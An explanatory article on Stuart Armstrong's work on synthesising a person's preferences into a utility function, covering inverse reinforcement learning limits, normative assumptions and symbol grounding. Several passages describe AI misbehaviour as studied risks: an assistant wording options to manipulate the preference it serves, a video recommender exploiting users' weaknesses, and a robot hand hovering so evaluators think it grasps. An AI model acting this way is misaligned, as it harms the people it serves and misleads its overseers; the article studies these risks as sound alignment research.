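# Summarising one person's preferences at a given time as a utility function

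## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, with higher numbers for the worlds that someone prefers. Between 2018 and 2021 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked on a procedure for constructing a utility function that summarises what one actual person prefers at a given time. He wanted it mainly for artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that acts for someone needs a definite account of what that person wants, and no such account exists ready-made.

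In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong works through the example of a person who likes eating bacon and also wants to keep slim. An assistant that shops for this person has to decide how much bacon to buy, but the evidence about what the person wants is mixed. The person sometimes indulges, but also feels sad about gaining weight, feels ashamed of lacking discipline, and occasionally takes steps in advance to avoid bacon. It is therefore unclear what the assistant should maximise.

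Suppose the assistant scores each way of living twice, from 0 to 1, once for bacon and once for slimness. Bacon every day gets 1 and 0, no bacon gets 0 and 1, and bacon at weekends gets, say, 0.6 and 0.8. If the person cares equally about both, the totals are 1, 1 and 1.4, and the assistant should buy bacon for the weekend. If slimness matters four times as much, the totals become 1, 4 and 3.8, and it should buy none. Nearly all the difficulty is in working out the scores and weights, and in deciding what to do when the person has no view.

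### Definitions

A person has a preference when they favour one situation over another. A utility function extends this to a ranking of every world against every other. Each world here includes the state of the person in it and the world's history, because people care about both. They want to feel satisfied with life, and many think it wrong to speak ill of the dead.

A reward function is a closely related idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. It typically scores what happens at each moment, and the system tries to get a high total over time. For example, a reward function might score each breakfast in a person's life, while a utility function scores the life as a whole. Armstrong wrote about rewards in 2018 and mostly about utility functions from 2019. In a footnote to *Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked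 example from 2019, he says that his example gives no reason to distinguish the two.

Armstrong writes U_H^t for the function constructed to summarise the preferences of a human H at or around a time t, and drops the t when the time does not matter. He speaks of synthesising this function rather than discovering it because he does not think H already has a utility function that someone need only measure, though the notation may give that impression. Interviewed in 2022 for the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that human values are "clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined full human utility function". More than one function could summarise H's preferences, and choosing among them requires assumptions that cannot be derived from data about H.

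The programme is still what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "preferentist", meaning it holds that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more humans. The paper criticises all such approaches, arguing in part that a single numerical scale neglects values that people may be unable to compare.

### Four defects in human values

Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. The bacon eater can illustrate all of these.

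The two wants contradict each other because more bacon means less slimness. Armstrong regards this as a mild problem, since two wants rarely oppose each other exactly. Some arrangement usually gives a fair amount of both, as eating bacon on weekends did above.

Values also change. In *Resolving human values*, Armstrong imagines that the person gives slimness a high weight because they currently take pride in being disciplined. They find slimming unpleasant, give up, and come to see themselves as someone who accepts their own foibles, and slimness now matters much less to them. An assistant that consulted the person before and after this change would receive different instructions.

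To show that preferences can be manipulated, he adds liposuction that costs nothing, so that the person could eat bacon every day and stay slim. Suppose that a description beginning "lazy people can cheat by" would turn the person against the operation, while one beginning "efficient people can optimise by" would win them over. An assistant that earns a higher score when the person approves then has a reason to choose the flattering wording, and so to shape the preference it is supposed to serve.

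The liposuction case depends on the person having had no opinion on the operation beforehand, which is what Armstrong means by underdefined. He gave a more serious example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). A country elects a dubious leader, who starts acting in authoritarian ways. Citizens have one mental category for tyranny, which people should resist, and another for the normal democratic process, whose bad results people should endure and vote out. The new situation has features of both. Armstrong says that people have no preference about it until they have thought about it, which is why they can easily go either way or be hypocritical.

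Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the hard defect in human preferences is that they are underdefined, and that the other three (contradiction, change and manipulability) are relatively easy. His remedies suggest that this ranking is right. Weights deal with contradiction, fixing a time t deals with change, and limits on how the AI may question the person deal with manipulation, but none of these creates a preference where the person has none. These gaps grow as the world becomes stranger, and a powerful AI could make it stranger. Armstrong thinks a large loss is likelier than a large gain where our moral categories start to break down, so he concludes that we should avoid such situations. He has no objection to a hugely transformed future in which the categories still hold.

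### The procedure in outline

Much research on AI safety tries to do without any such function. In the same interview, Armstrong mentions AI services without dangerous goals of their own, systems that have little impact on the world, and "oracles", from which people would get useful work without handing over control. Other proposals reach human values through a proxy, such as putting the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a room for 500 years, or simulating this, and adopting whatever comes out. Armstrong calls his own approach direct because he tries to define everything that needs defining. He argues that if humanity ever gets a fully aligned AI, almost all the problems on his list will have been solved "directly or indirectly", though he concedes that his claim depends heavily on that phrase.

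Other alignment researchers objected in 2019 that a superintelligent AI could work out for itself what people want, so its designers need only make it try to help. Armstrong replied that there is no definite fact about what people want until somebody adds assumptions about what counts as wanting. This reply is strong where a person's wants conflict or don't cover the case, but weaker where every sensible interpretation agrees. For example, we can know that the bacon eater would rather not be poisoned without a theory of preference. How much of the programme one thinks necessary therefore depends largely on how many important decisions one expects to resemble the liposuction case.

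The procedure has two main parts, which are identifying the pieces of a person's preferences and combining them. Armstrong finds that people have stronger opinions about the combining, because they can see how it works and how they would have done it differently. He considers the identifying more important, since it determines what the pieces are.

The utility function is built from partial preferences. Each one exists within one of the person's mental models and compares a few situations, taking everything else as given. For example, someone going to the cinema would prefer to bring a friend. The mental model behind this preference contains the film, the person, and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else affects it. Each partial preference also has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other partial preferences. A person has only a few of these models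 in mind at any moment, so the AI has to estimate how the person would respond to many short hypothetical questions.

Armstrong next sorts the partial preferences into kinds, because he treats them differently. Some concern the world, such as wanting national income to rise. Others concern the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true. Meta-preferences concern preferences themselves. For example, the bacon eater may wish to stop caring about weight. By default, Armstrong takes a weighted sum of preferences about the world. He considers identity preferences more fragile, so he combines them by a smoother rule meant to keep any of them from losing too much.

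Before adding the partial preferences together, the AI has to extend each one beyond the few situations it compares. The AI groups similar preferences and generalises from them, so that a fear of one dark alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft in all possible worlds. Armstrong expects machine learning to do this. The underdefined cases reappear at this step because the data never fully determine how to generalise.

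Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Some also change how preferences are combined. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, another reader's sympathetic response, describes a top-down process that combines the most abstract preferences first, updates the procedure, and then moves down a level. The output is a utility function over whole histories of the world. The final step is to check that the result is adequate, which roughly means that it avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's present values and gives their strong preferences strong influence.

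The procedure has defaults at every stage. Most people have no view on how to weigh their identity preferences against their preferences about the world, and Armstrong wants the procedure to reach an answer for them too. Someone with strong meta-preferences can override many of the defaults, within limits that keep the process from looping.

U_H^t summarises the preferences of one person. In 2018 Armstrong called conflicts between people the easier case and set them aside, and *Combining individual preference utility functions* treats merging as a separate job that begins once the individual functions exist. The obvious method would be to scale each person's function by some measure of intensity and add them up. Armstrong sees a difficulty in this, because people have many preferences about one another's behaviour and experiences, including wishes to spread a religion or a culture. A missionary's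 U_H^t would include such wishes in full, but it would not determine what everyone else should do about them.

### From 2018 to the present

*Resolving human values* already contained the proposal's aim and much of its structure. In it, Armstrong complained that earlier thinkers had either produced complete systems by ignoring vast parts of human values, as he thinks hedonic utilitarianism does, or analysed a tiny part thoroughly, as in the literature on trolley problems. He proposed to settle for an adequate system that covered all human values. Where a person had no view yet, the AI would predict the views they would form in futures where they developed naturally, without undue influence from the AI. He admitted that he had not yet defined those futures and that defining them was vital.

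The full research agenda followed on 17 June 2019, as version 0.9. It placed preferences inside mental models and replaced the long forecasts with short hypothetical questions asked at or around t. This can change the answer for the bacon eater. Under the 2018 scheme, an AI that foresees the diet failing and the person accepting their weight gives the preference for slimness less importance in advance. A function tied to t includes that preference by default at its current strength.

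When Armstrong published the agenda in 2019, he gave a "10+%" chance that a safe AI was possible by this route, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful for other methods of alignment. These figures were his impressions, with no calculation behind them, and the second is hard to test because "very useful" could mean many things. He said he saw many gaps in implementation but no large conceptual ones, though he pointed out that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who in the 1950s hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer, could have said the same with some justification.

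In the autumn of 2019 Armstrong tried the procedure on invented cases. *Toy model piece 1* began a series meant to run every step on a simple algorithm in place of a human; a later note marks its model as obsolete. The series led to *Full toy model*, which uses a robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes and has deliberately messy preferences. The procedure returns a utility function for the robot, but Armstrong made up the preferences himself, having found no suitable agent in the machine-learning literature, and he assumed that machine learning would recognise which of them belonged together. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the steps fit together than that they would work on a person. It also exposed a fault in the procedure. The robot had no preference between blue eggs on the conveyor belt and blue eggs elsewhere, and the procedure filled this gap with values that Armstrong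 found very odd.

By March 2022 Armstrong was working on a different formulation at a start-up, Aligned AI. In *We're Aligned AI AMA*, he quoted the company's founding belief that solving "value extrapolation" is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. Value extrapolation means extending values sensibly from the situations in which people formed them to new ones; he calls the general method concept extrapolation. The work now centred on the problem that preferences are underdefined, which had earlier been one of four problems. Armstrong has said that value extrapolation includes almost all his previous ideas, and that once it works, fragments of mental models would be much easier to build into a value function.

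His 2026 posts, collected as the *Value Generalisation Program*, continue in that direction. *Value generalisation 2* keeps one premise from 2019, that observation can test a model of the world but no ground truth exists for testing values and preferences. He has become more pessimistic about writing values down in advance. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that nobody can define human values safely across all possible futures, so an AI must be able to extend them as it goes. He adds that an AI aligned to our current selves might later pressure or trick us in circumstances where we don't yet have criteria for what counts as either. This is an argument against letting a function fixed at t govern an open-ended future, but a much weaker one against using U_H^t to summarise what somebody prefers at t.

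Armstrong has not replaced the 2019 percentages for the later programme. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026), he acknowledged that he had offered few probability estimates. His case rests on a judgement call that these problems belong together and that it makes sense to tackle them as one. He thinks the best way to find out whether this is right is to try.

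## Why can a person's preferences not be read off their behaviour?

The bacon eater's feelings conflicted, so an assistant might set them aside and look only at what the person buys. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Under this approach, if someone took the bacon when they could have had the salad for the same price, they preferred the bacon. The corresponding method in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

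*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL and its closest counterpart in economics. Researchers in both fields assume that people choose actions to maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what each action will lead to. Inferring preferences this way can work well. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

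Many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods relax the assumption that people act optimally to Boltzmann rationality, under which people take better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward from taking it and β measures how consistently the person picks the best action. With β = 1, an action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. This model allows for random mistakes, but not for consistent mistakes in one direction.

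People's behaviour can reflect mistaken expectations as well as preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after some sleepless nights. An observer who attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

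Some ambiguity remains even if the person is fully rational. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also has a theorem that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. A climber might take the same path whether she gets all her satisfaction at the summit or gets it gradually on the way up and loses it again on the way down. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because both rewards rank her options alike while the environment stays the same. Where it does matter, watching the person in several environments can reduce it, according to work by Cao and colleagues that Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When nobody knows how rational the person is, the resulting ambiguity is not mostly harmless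 and cannot be reduced this way.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A policy, written π, specifies what a person would do in every possible situation. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the person's policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation could not resolve any remaining doubt.

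Suppose that Dan plays a game with four counters on the table. The players take turns to remove one or two, Dan goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Dan could always win by taking one, because his opponent would have to leave him either one or two. Instead he takes two every time, his opponent takes the other two, and he loses. At least three planner-reward pairs fit every move he makes:

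- Dan wants to win and plays badly. He grabs as many counters as he can because this seems to bring him closer to the last one.
- Dan wants to lose, perhaps to please a child, and plays perfectly. Against an opponent who is trying to win, taking two guarantees defeat.
- Dan doesn't care who wins, and takes two out of habit.

A helpful assistant should teach Dan the winning move if he wants to win, and keep quiet if he wants to lose. Watching more games may rule out a particular pairing of reward and skill, but it never rules out a reward on its own. With five counters, taking two is the winning move. If Dan makes that move too and goes on to win, he cannot be a perfect player who wants to lose. He could still want to lose but play badly, taking counters in the mistaken belief that this is how to lose.

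Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this holds in general. For every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot exclude any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do as a result. Regret is the gap between the best possible score under a reward function and the score a policy achieves. Whatever policy an assistant adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. This is a worst case, and that reward function may be very unlikely.

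### Why simplicity does not help

Computer scientists have proved many "no free lunch" theorems of this kind, and they usually get around them by preferring simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends. The main result of the 2017 paper is that a preference for simplicity does not rule out a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner seems contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three pairs from the policy itself, which they call degenerate:

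- **A perfect maximiser.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account Dan loves taking two counters and always gets what he wants.
- **A perfect minimiser of the opposite reward.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest. Dan hates taking two counters and unfailingly does it.
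- **An agent with no reward.** Every action is worth 0, and the planner simply contains the policy.

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Let K be the length of the program for the simplest compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives π, so a program only slightly longer than K can produce the policy. A few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the perfect maximiser, these lines define a reward of 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Each degenerate pair therefore has complexity of at most K + c, where c is the length of the added code. No compatible pair has complexity below K, so the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest one.

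The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the right pair is one character long and the programs for all other pairs are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which short programs can express operations like picking the largest of several numbers. They concede that "reasonable" has no settled definition, but it would be strange to rely on an unreasonable language to identify the right pair.

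If a planner p and a reward function R fit the person's policy, then so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before doing what p does. The two minus signs cancel, and adding them takes almost no code, so the person's real reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether it is helping the person or thwarting them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is less certain. They present it as a conjecture, since a proof would need a definition of the right pair, which would probably solve the original problem. They point out that a full account of someone's biases contains a great deal of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price this person will pay for wine, and how much further for chocolate. The account also reflects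 the views of whoever draws it up, because judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked. Experts disagree too, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of a rational agent in AI research. The conjecture seems plausible, but the argument hardly needs it, because the sign reversal is enough to stop simplicity from picking out the right reward.

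Other measures of simplicity do no better. If running time counts as well as program length, the explanation in which the agent has no reward is still just as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a person who has no reward in half of all situations and is a perfect maximiser in the rest.

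### Normative assumptions

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. These "normative assumptions" cover which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The argument is related to David Hume's claim that no statement about what is the case entails a statement about what ought to be.

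The normative assumptions needed to infer preferences from behaviour may still be uncontroversial and easy to find. If Dan groans whenever he loses, almost anyone would infer that he wants to win. But the groan is also behaviour, and so is his answer if somebody asks him what he wants. An observer who takes the groan as disappointment, or the answer as sincere, has already made a normative assumption.

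Some of these assumptions concern whether a person has a preference at all. Someone who must choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a model to show that a fully rational person in this position looks to an observer like someone who makes random mistakes. An assistant that sees only the choices cannot tell whether there is an error to correct.

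Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the gap as H(R, p) > H(π), where R is the reward, p is the planner, π is the policy, and H is entropy, the amount of information needed to remove one's uncertainty. Anyone who knows the reward and the planner can work out the policy, but the policy is not enough to work out the reward and the planner. Normative assumptions have to supply the missing information. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to labels in a mostly unlabelled data set. One label might be that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another might be that moral values matter more than tastes in food.

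It is still an open question how many labels would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that, given a few minimal assumptions, the rest could be inferred from the data, whereas Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out a full list by hand would be "prohibitively complex". They expect programmers to work by trial and error, adding assumptions and seeing what the AI then does. These positions are compatible if some assumptions can generate many others. For example, a system that is allowed to treat people's judgements of one another as evidence gets a new label from each judgement.

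A poker example in the 2017 paper suggests that a useful assumption might be found in how people reach their decisions. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he probably will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action through different calculations. Someone who could inspect those calculations, and who knew what their terms referred to, could tell which reward Alice wanted. Armstrong's later programme uses this approach, with the normative assumption that preferences are found in people's mental models.

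### Can better models of people fill the gap?

Even if psychology provides decent models of how people fall short of rationality, those models may not give decent estimates of what people want. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If people are Boltzmann-rational, and the observer knows their environment and how heavily they discount the future, IRL recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, even if the observer is wrong about β. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or how the environment works, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be much better than an unrelated one.

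This happens because two rewards can differ by large terms that cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. These results concern guarantees over all conceivable rewards, so bad cases might be rare in practice. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of these cases could be avoided by ruling out in advance the rewards that cause them. That would add an assumption about what people want, and the assumption must not exclude the true reward.

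Even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to identify their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than the exponential discounting that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes. In its example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The person divides costs and benefits one step away by 2 and those two steps away by 3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

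What the person does next depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person exercises anyway. A naive person buys the membership and goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and never buys it. The same reward produces three kinds of behaviour, so an observer has to assume which kind of person this is. Skalse and Abate prove that even with the right assumption and unlimited data, an observer cannot in general learn enough about the reward to work out what the person should do if they discounted the future consistently.

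Knowing a person's bias can sometimes help an observer infer their preferences. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues describe states in which a rational agent would move away from a hole whatever its goals, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic person in the same state takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the person's preference.

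Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead of assuming them. They generated 8,000 demonstrations from simulated agents that moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some agents were short-sighted or over-confident, for example, and half of the agents also acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model how an agent plans, assuming that it plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then inferred the rewards, planned optimally for them, and measured how much of the attainable true reward this earned, averaged over 12 kinds of agent.

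| What the method assumes about the demonstrator | Share of attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Goals known in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Close to rational, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| Neither known goals nor near-rationality | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with help. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, the method in the last row still predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from an assumption of near-rationality. But it identified almost nothing about why the demonstrator took those actions, much as the theorem would suggest.

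The table also suggests how few normative assumptions might be enough. Assuming only that the agent was roughly competent raised the score from almost nothing to 86%. But that is a strong assumption, and the agents were simulated and had simple tasks. People are not roughly competent at everything, and it is when they fail that an assistant most needs to know what they were trying to do. Using tasks whose goals are known has a similar weakness, because somebody has to say what the goals are, and the person has to make the same kinds of mistake in other tasks. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

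Knowing someone's goal also would not reveal everything about how they will act. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that always picks the treatment it expects to work best. Two models of the disease make identical predictions for ordinary patients but differ for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. For those patients, the two treatments' success rates are 80% and 20% under one model, and 40% and 80% under the other. An observer who has seen only ordinary patients cannot tell which model the AI has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose for patients on the second drug.

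*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses mistakes that come from false beliefs. In a well-known experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball but looked as if it were holding it. If the designers know that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can attribute the good marks to grasping rather than hovering.

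Lang and Forré represent an evaluator's belief as a list of features, each with a strength. The evaluator's mark is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its value. Suppose an evaluator always believes that a grasped ball and a tidy table occur together, and gives this combination 3. The two features could have values of 1 and 2, or 2 and 1, and the marks would be the same. This matters only if the robot can produce one feature without the other. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination that can actually occur.

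That is a real identifiability result, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge. Lang and Forré assume that everything about the evaluator's feedback, including which features the person thinks in and what they believe on seeing each video, is known except the values themselves. They also assume that the marks faithfully express how much the person values what they believe happened. This normative assumption rules out the perfect minimiser. They later replace the requirement for an exact model of beliefs with one for a model flexible enough to cover the true one. They propose building it from large pretrained AI models, but had not yet tried this.

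Gorman and Armstrong have a different objection to learning people's biases first. They agree that someone who knew a person's planner and policy could deduce the reward, apart from preferences that could never affect any action. But an AI with that knowledge could exploit the person before learning what they value. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. They used five numbers to represent what the user enjoys and five to represent the user's weakness for tricks such as cliff-hangers.

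A system that knew all ten numbers got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but their average score was about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. A system that chose what the user would most enjoy got only 46% finished and scored about +3. Among the systems that aimed only to get videos watched, the one that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm, and the one that started with only their weaknesses exploited them as fully as it could. Gorman and Armstrong built part of this result into the model by counting only enjoyment as a benefit. They advise having an AI learn a person's values directly, instead of first learning the person's biases and then working back from behaviour.

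## What is a partial preference, and what do its terms refer to?

Armstrong locates partial preferences in people's mental models, where each contrasts situations along a single axis. His examples include "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to go down a certain alley for fear of muggers. Someone with the second thought compares going down the alley with staying out of it, but has not considered what they would do if the alley were the only way out of a fire.

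The theorem about Dan and his counters doesn't rule out this definition, because the theorem concerns only what a person does, and two people can behave identically in every situation but think differently. If Dan imagines taking the last counter and likes this better than imagining his opponent taking it, he wants to win, and his losing move is a mistake. Armstrong notes that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. If that role includes only outward behaviour, two systems that behave alike must have the same preferences, whereas Armstrong's definition allows their preferences to differ.

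Looking inside people's mental models also helps to separate what they want from what they believe. Armstrong imagines someone who wants to date a particular person because they expect this to make them happy and respected. Their behaviour shows only that they are pursuing the relationship, but their mental model includes the happiness and respect they expect from it. The AI would record happiness and respect as the preferences, and would steer them away from the relationship if it was going to bring neither.

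Armstrong says explicitly that he chose to define preferences as these features of the brain. Somebody else could use the word for what a person would want after years of reflection, and no brain scan would show which definition was right. But the definition can be judged by whether it picks out things that people recognise as their preferences. It seems to do well in clear cases. A newly hatched turtle walks towards the light, which used to lead to the sea, but Armstrong describes it as acting on instinct without comparing anything, so it has no partial preference for the sea. People who fear flying and wish they didn't are harder to classify. Armstrong suggests that such fears could count as subconscious partial preferences, but admits that this gets confusing when the person half endorses the fear, as on a roller coaster.

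### Two formal definitions

Armstrong first formalised the idea in *Partial preferences and models*, a post that preceded the agenda. He divides the facts about a world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background, which is everything else. Let y stand for one way the foreground could be, z for one way the background could be, and (y, z) for the world that combines them. A partial preference consists of two versions of the foreground, y+ and y−, and the judgement that

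(y+, z) is a better world than (y−, z), for every z in Z,

where Z is the set of normal backgrounds.

Suppose someone would rather run home than walk. Running is y+ and walking is y−, and the foreground might include how tired they are and whether they will be in time to meet a friend. The background includes the GDP of Sweden and the number of deaths from malaria. These facts are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, since a sudden fall in Sweden's GDP to zero might well affect how fast the person went. Nobody has an explicit list of what counts as normal, and people's assumptions about it are often wrong. Armstrong thinks this rarely matters, since believing that malaria kills thousands is as irrelevant to how someone gets home as believing that it kills millions.

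The definition failed on the simple thought "the more people smile, the better the world is". If y− is one person smiling and y+ is two, the definition ranks two smiles above one but doesn't cover three. Extending it would take a separate partial preference for three smiles over two, another for four over three, and so on. But the person has a single thought, and the definition was supposed to describe the thoughts people actually have.

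A reader also found a mathematical fault in the definition, which requires the worlds to split smoothly into foreground and background. Some sets of worlds can't be split this way. The reader's example was a set of worlds that form two Möbius strips (loops with a half-twist), where everything on one strip is better than everything on the other. If the background runs round the loop, the twist prevents the split, so the definition cannot express even this obvious preference. The reader admitted that the example was artificial, but wanted a definition that would still work after unexpected discoveries in physics. Armstrong replied that he had already replaced the definition.

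The replacement, from July 2019, was a preorder, a relation between worlds written w ≤ w′, which here means that w′ is at least as good as w. A preorder requires that w ≤ w for every world, and that if w1 ≤ w2 and w2 ≤ w3, then w1 ≤ w3. A world w is strictly worse than w′, written w < w′, if w ≤ w′ but not w′ ≤ w. A preorder can leave two worlds uncompared.

Let w(n, v) be a world in which n people are smiling and v describes everything else that matters. The thought about smiles then becomes:

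w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m.

It follows that w(1, v) < w(2, v) < w(3, v), so three smiles are better than two, and two are better than one. The preorder does not compare three smiles in the rain with two in the sunshine, because those worlds differ in v. That seems right, since the thought was only about smiles. A later step of the procedure turns these orderings into numbers and brings in the person's other preferences.

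Preorders also allow circular preferences. Armstrong's example is the opinion that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, which gives Sydney ≤ Perth, Perth ≤ Darwin and Darwin ≤ Sydney. The last two imply Perth ≤ Sydney, so Sydney and Perth are equally good, and the same reasoning applies to Darwin. Armstrong removes the contradiction by merging all the worlds in such a circle into one point. Someone who felt strongly that each city was better than the one before it then counts as indifferent between them. Armstrong expects circular cases to be rare.

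The preorder no longer has a foreground or a background, and Armstrong conceded that it is a much less intuitive picture of how people think. He did not regard it as final. He thought the best way to represent mental models had to be found empirically, by looking at how people model things in their brains. He revised the definition again in September 2019.

### How do mental symbols connect to the world?

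A preorder ranks worlds, but an AI that examines a brain has to work out that ranking from neurons. To learn that someone would rather be rich than poor, it has to identify which neurons encode "I", "rich" and the wish itself, and work out what "I" and "rich" refer to in the world. This is the symbol grounding problem. Philosophers have often asked whether a machine's symbols could mean anything at all, while Armstrong asks how well a particular symbol tracks a particular thing.

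*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* proposes that an internal variable X is a symbol for an external variable x, within a set of environments, if knowing X allows one to predict x well in those environments. One possible measure is the conditional entropy H(x | X), the uncertainty about x that remains when X is known, which is low for a good symbol.

Armstrong thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a symbol is grounded without specifying the set of environments. The philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong's explanation is that the thermostat's internal variable tracks temperature very well in a laboratory, but badly outside a narrow range of conditions. In a house, somebody might leave the thermometer in the sun or connect the thermostat to a different wire. The variable would still track the current in the wire,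 so it is more accurate to describe the thermostat as measuring current. A person determined to get the temperature right would move the thermometer into the shade, and could outwit a clumsy prankster, though perhaps not a brilliant one. Armstrong thinks that even a superintelligent robot would fail in some environments.

Two meanings can also be impossible to tell apart in one environment but easy to separate in another. Suppose someone trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output could equally well stand for "cat" or "black", because the pictures contain no white cats or black dogs. Armstrong calls the concepts that vary together with a symbol its web of connotations. The web of "cat" includes "black" in the training pictures, but in the world at large it includes "has paws" and not "black". Such correlations make grounding easier for most partial preferences,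 which concern ordinary life. Being rich, having money and being able to buy things nearly always go together there, so the AI need not decide which of these the person means by "rich".

Prediction is a good way to test a proposed meaning, but searching for the meaning that predicts best is dangerous. Armstrong describes a guard who looks into a greenhouse for intruders. A variable in the guard's brain switches on when the guard believes there is an intruder, which can also happen because of a mannequin or a gas that causes delusions. An AI that searched for the closest possible correlation would decide that the variable stands for "a visible intruder, or a convincing mannequin, or a delusion-inducing gas". Under that definition, the guard would never be mistaken. The AI could even list all the states a nearby waterfall was in whenever the variable was on, and conclude that the guard was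 detecting those states. Armstrong calls this error symbol grounding overfitting. His remedy is to penalise complicated definitions and to use only external concepts that make sense without reference to the guard.

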